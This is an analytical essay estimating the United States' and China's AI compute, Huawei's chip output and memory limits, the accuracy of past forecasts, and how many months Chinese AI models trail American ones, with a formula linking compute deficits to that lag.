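Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about 5 million, more than the top of ChinaTalk's range for all of China. Epoch put the Chinese share at just over 5%, but that figure excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from the smaller Chinese designers.

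The compute deficit, the factor by which the leader's compute exceeds the follower's, therefore depends on which chips count as China's. With 14 million H100e for the US, the deficit is about 13 using Epoch's 5%, 8 using every chip inside China, and 5 if rented chips are included. A forecast could be right about one of these figures and appear wrong by a factor of two or more when checked against another.

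These figures are already out of date because the stock is growing so fast. In a report on Huawei updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia would produce 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the whole world had at the start of the year, and that Huawei would produce 880,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, based on customs records and Chinese production. Applying these shares to the 2025 stock plus Nvidia's 2026 output gives about 31 million for the US and 4 million for China. Adding Huawei's 2026 output to the chips China already had gives 2.7 million, before counting newly smuggled chips or other domestic ones. Excluding rented chips, a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026 is thus 3 to 4 million H100e in China and about 30 million in the US, or roughly eight to ten times as many.

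The gap is also visible in individual data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest American data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e. On paper, that is more computing power than all the AI chips in ChinaTalk's domestic total.

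### What a count of chips leaves out

Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, but only about 4% as much computing power. Even within China, chips differ enough to make counts misleading. Alibaba had sold 470,000 of its own AI chips by the time of ChinaTalk's estimate, but together they have only as much computing power as 70,500 H100s.

Take 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, using the specifications that Blablová and Rahman collected:

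1. Rated speed. The 910C performs 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the H100 performs 989 trillion. The ratio is 0.76, so the chips equal 76,000 H100s.
2. Memory bandwidth. The 910C moves 3.2 terabytes a second and the H100 moves 3.3. For work that mainly waits for memory, such as generating long answers, the chips could equal 97,000 H100s.
3. Measured speed. At the 60% of the H100's performance that DeepSeek measured, the chips equal 60,000.
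4. Usable share. Large clusters lose time to crashes and slow links. If an Ascend cluster spends only 80% as much of its time on useful work as an Nvidia cluster (an assumption for illustration), 48,000 remain.

Nvidia's newer B300 is rated at 2.5 times the H100's speed, so the 48,000 H100s are equivalent to about 19,000 B300s. The same shipment could appear as 100,000 chips in the news and as 19,000 B300 equivalents in a forecast of training capacity.

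H100e is a better guide to how much training a country can do than to how many users it can serve. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H100's rated speed, so the 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally count as only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 also has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running models.

Chip counts also distort growth rates. Epoch expects Huawei's output to rise from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, an increase of nearly 90%. But Huawei's main new chip, the Ascend 950, has a lower rated speed than the 910C and half that of an H100, so computing power would rise only about 60%, from roughly 550,000 to 880,000 H100 equivalents.

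The same problem affects the self-sufficiency ratio, the share of its AI chips that China supplies itself. Bank research is often cited for a figure of about 41%, and a simple count of chips gives a similar result. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chipmakers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the market fell below 60%. Other ratios measure spending, such as Morgan Stanley's forecast, relayed by the cloud company Spheron, that domestic suppliers could reach 86% of a market worth about $67 billion by 2030.

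ChinaTalk estimates that domestic chips provide 66% of the computing power in China's legal supply, 50% of all computing power inside the country, and 32% if rented chips are also counted. These figures count a chip as domestic if a Chinese company designed and sold it, wherever its parts were made. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

The self-sufficiency ratio can also rise without China making more chips. If Chinese companies keep selling 1.65 million chips a year and imports fall from 2.4 million to 200,000, the ratio rises from 41% to 89%. Spheron relays a TrendForce forecast that domestic chips will have nearly 90% of the Chinese market by the end of 2026. Because Beijing has kept most H200s out, this forecast could come true while Chinese developers remain short of chips.

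### Wafers and memory

SMIC's capacity is no longer the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If Huawei got 20,000 of those wafers a month, with 80 dies per wafer, a 40% yield and two dies per chip, it would have enough dies for 320,000 chips a month, or 3.8 million a year. SMIC's capacity also goes to phone chips and to other AI chip designers such as Cambricon, but Huawei could still get enough dies for far more than the 1.5 million chips expected in 2026.

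Yield still matters, because it determines how much of that capacity Huawei has to use. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of dies without one shrinks exponentially with their size:

yield = e<sup>−(defects per cm² × die area in cm²)</sup>

Epoch gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At this rate, only 18% of the 910C's dies (about 665 mm²) and 35% of the Ascend 950's dies (about 400 mm²) would be free of defects. Real yields may be higher, because designers can switch off faulty parts and still sell a chip. But the calculation shows why Huawei would accept a slower chip when it moved from TSMC's dies to SMIC's.

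High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before US controls took full effect. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls on December 2, 2024, and the compliance deadline. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips. SMIC and TSMC supplied enough dies for Huawei to build more chips than it did in 2025, but there was not enough memory to go with them.

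China's own supply of stacked memory is small. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Most forecasts of Huawei's output are based on this memory limit.

### Forecasts of Huawei's output

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Blablová and Rahman reported a Huawei target of 400,000 and warned that actual production might be lower. In September Patel and colleagues rejected the US figure and forecast 805,000. Epoch later estimated 800,000, which would make the US figure too low by a factor of four.

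Epoch's figure is itself an estimate, and it is not independent of the forecast, because Epoch uses some of SemiAnalysis's data on memory and wafers. Analysts disagree even about earlier years. For 2024, Blablová and Rahman cited a report of 200,000 Ascends, while Patel and colleagues counted 507,000. But the low figures are hard to reconcile with what Huawei says it has installed since. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's statement that it has deployed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C. If each has the full 384 chips, they contain more than 384,000 in total.

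The forecasts for 2026 show a different kind of error. Patel and colleagues wrote that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026, and that Chinese memory would suffice for only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch now expects 1.5 million:

| Chips in Epoch's 2026 estimate | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled, or smuggled in 2025 |
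| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

The forecast for Chinese HBM, 250,000 to 300,000 chips, was close to Epoch's figure of 240,000, but total output was at least five times the forecast. Some of the difference comes from smuggling, which Patel and colleagues had explicitly excluded, and from a stockpile that lasted longer than they expected. The largest part comes from Huawei's decision to build half its chips without HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei used it in a chip for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's input, where memory bandwidth matters less.

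The error is smaller when measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), because most of the unexpected chips are weak. The forecast implied at most about 230,000 H100e, and Epoch expects 880,000, about four times as many. The weak chips also help little with training, so the unexpected output should have changed forecasts of Chinese models less than forecasts of chip output.

The Council on Foreign Relations argued that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimates, by which a hundred times Huawei's 2025 output would be 55 million H100e, more than twice what Nvidia is making in 2026. The Council's claim is more plausible if Huawei started from about 200,000 chips, the US officials' figure. Its broader conclusion that Huawei would not catch up still agrees with Epoch's, so a large error in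 estimating Chinese output can leave the comparison with the US almost unchanged.

Some forecasts of Chinese compute were too low, but others were too high. When the US agreed to license H200 sales, some forecasters expected those chips to provide more than half of the compute China would acquire in 2026. They correctly predicted the supply of chips but did not foresee that Beijing would keep most of them out of mainland China.

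### AI 2027 and CloudMatrix

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast that China would have about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, made up of smuggled chips, older purchases and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. Epoch's figure of about 10% is close, and Epoch puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's. The accompanying compute forecast was also close on the world total. It started from 10 million H100e in March 2025 and assumed growth of 2.25 times a year, which gives 18 million at the end of 2025, compared with Epoch's 20 million.

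Some readers objected that the forecast neglected CloudMatrix 384, a system Huawei presented the same month. It connects 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that they can work almost like one large computer. SemiAnalysis calculated that it performs 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, almost double Nvidia's comparable system at the time. Each Huawei chip was a third as fast as Nvidia's, but the system had five times as many.

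The objection matters little for a forecast of China's share of compute. CloudMatrix connects chips that Huawei has already made, and 384 of them are equivalent to about 300 H100e whether or not they are connected. Even if *AI 2027* had missed all these chips, the thousand systems that Huawei reports would add about 300,000 H100e, or around 1% of the world's compute in 2026. The system also used imported dies and memory, so it did not show that China could make more chips on its own.

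CloudMatrix matters more for the usable share, because chips wait for data less often when the links between them are faster. Anyone forecasting the largest training run possible on Chinese chips should have accounted for it. But Huawei's software still limits how much of the system's speed developers can use, and Epoch found too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that larger systems make up for weaker chips.

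| Forecast | Predicted | Later estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials, June 2025 | At most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | 800,000 | Too low by a factor of 4 |
| Huawei's reported target, 2025 | 400,000 Ascends in 2025 | 800,000 | Too low by a factor of 2 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | 800,000 | About right, with shared data |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 Ascends in 2026 from Chinese HBM alone | 240,000 from Chinese HBM, 1.5 million in total | Right about HBM, far too low as a total |
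| IDC, 2025 | 1,037 exaflops in China at the end of 2025 | 1,590 | Too low by a third, if the measures match |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | China has 12% of world compute in mid-2026 | About 10% | Slightly too high |

The forecasts of Huawei's output missed by much more than the forecast of China's share of world compute. One reason is that domestic chips are only part of China's compute, so doubling Huawei's output would not double China's total. Another is that the world total was growing quickly, so even a large surprise in Chinese production was small by comparison.

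### The roadmap to 2028

Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, and admitted it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. Huawei can launch a chip once the design is finished, but it needs enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to ship the chip in volume. As long as HBM is the bottleneck, an earlier launch adds computing power only if the new chip provides more of it per gigabyte of HBM. A forecaster who moved all of Huawei's future output forward by nine months would therefore be wrong to assume that an earlier design means earlier volume production.

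Epoch expects the bottleneck to change by 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and produces 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Its output is therefore nearly 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028 CXMT's expansion should reduce Nvidia's advantage in HBM supply to 11 times, but Nvidia's better chips should raise its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to about 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. Huawei would then make around a million H100e a year.

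This forecast has the same weakness as SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026, because it counts only chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch notes that Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more chips with slower memory, but says a severe shortage could change them. The 1% is therefore better read as a low estimate than a central one. Smuggling could also raise the figure, but only to 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got at home, which Epoch calls implausible.

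## How far behind are Chinese AI models?

The United States has roughly eight to ten times as much AI compute as China, yet in 2026 the best Chinese models were only about half a year behind the best American ones. Estimates of the gap vary widely, ranging from a couple of weeks to about six months for one Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Much of the disagreement arises because evaluators chose different tests and counted the months differently.

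### From test scores to months

To measure a lag, an evaluator first has to put all models on one scale of capability. Most use item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the simplest version. CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(capability − difficulty)</sup>)

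A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Software then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

CAISI scores AI models in points, and each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. In its May 2026 evaluation, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

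The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. It also gives each benchmark a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−slope × (capability − difficulty)</sup>)

Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores mean anything.

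The lag looks back to when the US frontier was at China's current level. The catch-up time looks forward, and is how long the best Chinese model will take to reach today's US frontier. If A(t) is the capability of the US frontier at time t and C(t) is that of the best Chinese model, then

C(t) = A(t − lag)

C(t + catch-up time) = A(t)

If the catch-up time is 11 months, the best Chinese model will match today's US frontier in 11 months, and the lag will then be 11 months. A catch-up time is therefore a forecast of a future lag. Anyone who gives a catch-up time longer than the current lag is predicting that China will fall further behind.

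Scores rise in jumps as new models come out, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, at 151.6. That is between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5 but five counting from Gemini 3 Pro. Analysts can avoid choosing between these starting points by fitting a smooth trend line to each country's models, but trend lines hide sudden changes.

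### Measurements up to mid-2026

Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

A related measurement compares open-weight models, the best of which have recently been Chinese, with closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported in May that the lag had averaged four months since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch found in October 2025. The average capability gap was 8 ECI points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so converting the points into months by those release dates would give about twice the reported lag.

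CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and gave each field equal weight. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. It scored 96% or 97% on each of the three mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5, but 32% on a set of difficult hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

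CAISI had found a similar pattern when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. The model outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93% to 92%, but solved 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark on which GPT-5 solved 74%. A single estimate of how far Chinese AI lags averages over skills with very different gaps.

DeepSeek's own results showed a shorter lag. On the benchmarks it chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper said that V4 trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Within weeks of the model's release, estimates of its lag ranged from two to eight months.

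### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. K3 had beaten both American models there at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see.

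The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated the lag on two indexes. On one, the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, K3 came third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting from the American models just above and just below K3 gave a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, and trend lines gave 2.9 months.

On the other index, the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 from published benchmark results. That put K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 5, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months.

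The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in K3's score, which had a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch's table from May, the first American model to reach the lower figure was GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and the first to reach the upper one was GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The lag could therefore have been anywhere from just under three months to just over seven. Epoch has also changed how it calculates this uncertainty. Its new statistical model, presented in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

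To estimate the catch-up time, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, as the US frontier, with an estimated ECI of 161. The Chinese trend line reaches that score on March 7, 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Moonshot's own trend line is steeper and reaches it on December 23, 2026, after 8.6 months. Counted from K3's launch instead, the main estimate is under eight months. Both figures are longer than K3's lag, so scaling01 was in effect predicting that the lag would grow.

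The two indexes also lead to different long-run projections. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, while on the ECI the lines never cross.

Other estimates of K3's lag relied more on judgment. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute gave the lowest, as reported in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argued that the gap, previously debated as six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated a lag of four months or more, with a median guess of six, partly because he expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

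| Estimate of Kimi K3's lag | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A couple of weeks | Fedasiuk, in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | Overall judgment |
| 1.2–1.6 months | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, nearest models |
| 2.9 months | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, trend lines |
| 3–5 months | Interconnects | Overall judgment |
| 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 | Estimated ECI, nearest models |
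| 6 months, at least 4 | thezvi | Overall judgment |
| 6.1 months | scaling01 | Estimated ECI, trend lines |

Two government testers, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), examined K3's hacking skills within a week of its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 achieved it on none.

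The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven of ten. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so even a complete attack shows only that a model can break into small, weakly protected systems. The testers called their results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months. Still, a model one or two months behind in hacking would be unlikely to fail on all 41 flaws.

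### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement about K3 comes from the choice of benchmarks. Of the 35 that Moonshot reported, 24 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to complete a task in many steps. None tested hacking, biology or very long documents. By scaling01's count, agentic tasks and short coding problems also make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 first predicted K3's ECI from its Artificial Analysis score and got 158.3, 2.8 points above the later estimate. The US frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, so that difference equals more than two months of US progress.

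The gap tends to look smallest on leaderboards based on user votes. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 called it "effectively closed" on one such leaderboard. Users mostly ask questions that several models can answer well, so their votes reflect style as well as ability and are weak evidence of performance on the hardest tasks.

Percentages can also make a large gap look small. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had narrowed to around 3%, the lowest on record. On the ECI, K3's estimated 155.5 is also about 3% below Fable 5's 160. But Epoch could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing anything of substance. The gap would then be 0.4%, even though K3 would still be about five months behind.

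Developers can also train their models to do well on well-known tests. Epoch warns that developers of open-weight models seem to do this more aggressively, in which case the true gap is larger than the one the ECI measures. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro seem consistent with this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private one that CAISI built, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

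But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one, almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the private test may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. K3 also did very well on AA-Briefcase, a fully private set of office tasks, such as preparing spreadsheets from thousands of files, that Moonshot could not have trained on. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 scored 1,543 and Fable 5 scored 1,574. If these ratings work like those in chess, Fable 5 would win a direct comparison only about 54% of the time. Training for the tests can therefore explain only part of K3's strong results.

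On office work, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot ran all its own benchmarks at maximum effort, the setting at which K3 reasons longest before answering, and thezvi noted that this typically uses far more text than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol do in similar tests. K3 was cheaper on the Artificial Analysis index, at $0.94 per task against $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Two models with equal scores may therefore differ greatly in usefulness to a company that needs fast answers, and their order can change from one kind of work to another. CAISI limits this problem by giving every model the same budget on each agentic benchmark.

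Release dates are another source of error, because American companies sometimes use a model internally for weeks before they announce it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, and counting from then instead of from the announcement would add six weeks to the catch-up time. Moonshot may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, which could add another month to the gap. A new American model far above K3 lengthens the catch-up time but doesn't change K3's lag, which depends only on when the US frontier passed K3's level.

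The lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops. Most estimates of K3's lag date from the week of its launch, when the lag was at its lowest. If no better Chinese model had appeared before Moonshot launched K3's successor on October 24, the ECI lag would have grown from about five months to more than eight. This difference in timing is one reason Epoch's long-run average of seven months can be higher than most estimates for K3.

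Many evaluators also have a stake in the answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek sell their models, and China Daily is a state newspaper. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the US export controls. CAISI took precautions in its DeepSeek evaluation by choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. But its choice of fields still affects the result, since hacking and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek did poorly, make up two fifths of the total.

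### How much progress is in a month?

The same lag in months is a bigger disadvantage when AI is improving quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since then, which Epoch AI compares with 6 points a year for models without that ability. A seven-month lag is a gap of 8.2 points at the faster rate and 3.5 points at the slower one.

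The research group METR uses a more concrete measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. A model seven months ahead could then handle tasks about three times as long at the faster pace, or 1.6 times as long at the slower pace.

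The lag can therefore shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. Anthropic's models have improved by about 18 ECI points a year, even without Mythos Preview, which is faster than the frontier as a whole. If the whole frontier improved at that rate, K3's lag of 5.3 months would equal 8 points, almost the same as a seven-month lag at 14 points a year. The lag would have shrunk by a quarter, but the gap in capability would have barely changed. This is what thezvi meant when he wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that "the months are denser now".

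So a forecaster who expects faster progress should not assume that a stable lag in months means a stable gap in points. If the pace doubles and the lag stays at six months, the gap doubles. People defending a computer network can use the lag to estimate how long they have before anyone can download a model as good at hacking as today's best. The gap in points is more useful for judging how much better one country's AI would be in a direct contest.

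### The newest models

The most recent measurements mainly concern hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, could build complete, working attacks on software without human help, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to show this skill. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and presented the result as a warning about open-weight models, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

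GLM-5.3 was probably still less skilled than Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on Epoch's hacking index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A follower can acquire a new skill some time before it matches the leader at it.

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24 and published its weights in November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* claims major advances in coding, 3D modeling and financial research. The model builds on K3 with much more reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights.

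Even so, K3.1 Pro did well in British tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compared it with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than the one K3 had faced. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on one of these networks, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

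The comparison implies a lag of four months, or five if measured to the release of the weights. In July, before K3, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It now says the July gap has broadly held. Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, so the company may be closer to the frontier than this test suggests.

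Mythos 5 represented the US frontier in June. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If Chinese developers need more than five months to match them, the lag will grow again.

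## How does a shortage of chips turn into a gap between models?

A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can train roughly the model that the rival could train when it had that much compute. If the rival's compute has been growing tenfold a year, that was 12 months ago. A realistic calculation also has to include improvements in training methods. Using current best guesses, this calculation gives China a lag of about seven months, close to the average Epoch AI has measured. Chinese developers may therefore need no special advantage to be this close behind, although the guesses are too uncertain to rule one out.

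### From a compute deficit to a lag

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A new method that reaches the same capability with half the compute doubles effective compute. Suppose that the US frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, and that the best Chinese developer always has k times less. The lag is then the time that the frontier took to grow by a factor of k:

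g<sup>lag</sup> = k

lag in years = ln k ÷ ln g

If k and g are both 10, the lag is 12 months. If the frontier grows only fourfold a year, the same deficit gives a lag of 20 months, because the leader took longer to build its advantage.

The formula assumes that both sides use compute equally well. If the follower uses its compute *a* times as efficiently as the leader, its effective deficit is *k* ÷ *a*. Suppose that *k* and *g* are both 10 but the observed lag is seven months. In seven months the frontier grows by a factor of 10<sup>7/12</sup>, or 3.8, so the follower's effective deficit is 3.8 instead of 10. The follower must be using its compute about 2.6 times as efficiently as the leader.

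The current value of g is probably much higher than 10. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 each year for software progress, meaning better algorithms and data, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Multiplying 5 by 10 gives a g of 50.

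| Software progress per year | g | Lag if k = 10 and a = 1 | Follower's advantage (a) implied by a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 | 12 months | 2.6 |
| 3× | 15 | 10 months | 2.1 |
| 10× | 50 | 7 months | 1.0 |
| 50× | 250 | 5 months | 0.4 |

In the last row, Chinese developers would be using their compute less than half as well as American ones. A seven-month lag is consistent with followers being much better or much worse at using chips, depending on how much efficiency improves each year, which nobody knows well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates of 3 to 4 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute and found a median of around 10 times, but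 individual cases ranged from 2 to 400 times.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls, which is the rate most relevant to followers. It estimated that this compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025, which would make the lag about five to six months. But some of the models behind that estimate reached the existing level with help from stronger models, so the estimate already includes part of the follower's advantage. A forecaster who uses it and then adds that advantage separately would count part of it twice.

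Because the formula uses logarithms, large errors in the compute estimate cause fairly small errors in the estimated lag. Doubling China's compute deficit adds about two months to the lag if g is 50 and about three and a half if g is 10.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The tenfold deficit is a rough figure, near the top of the range for the two countries' chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also uses it for companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so its advantage over either one was even larger.

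The formula also assumes steady growth. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, but the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows only 2.5-fold, so developers can't keep up the faster rate forever. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year and software progress continued at the same rate, g would fall to 25 and the lag would be nearly nine months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that software progress would slow too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, progress slows in proportion to the growth of compute. That would reduce g to about 9 and extend the lag to just over a year, even if neither side's relative position changed.

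Software progress may also bring larger gains to developers with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If modern methods followed the same pattern, a developer with a tenth of the compute would gain about 2.6 times less efficiency from them, enough to cancel the advantage in the first row of the table. But those experiments were tiny by current standards, and Chinese and American developers both switched to Transformers years ago.

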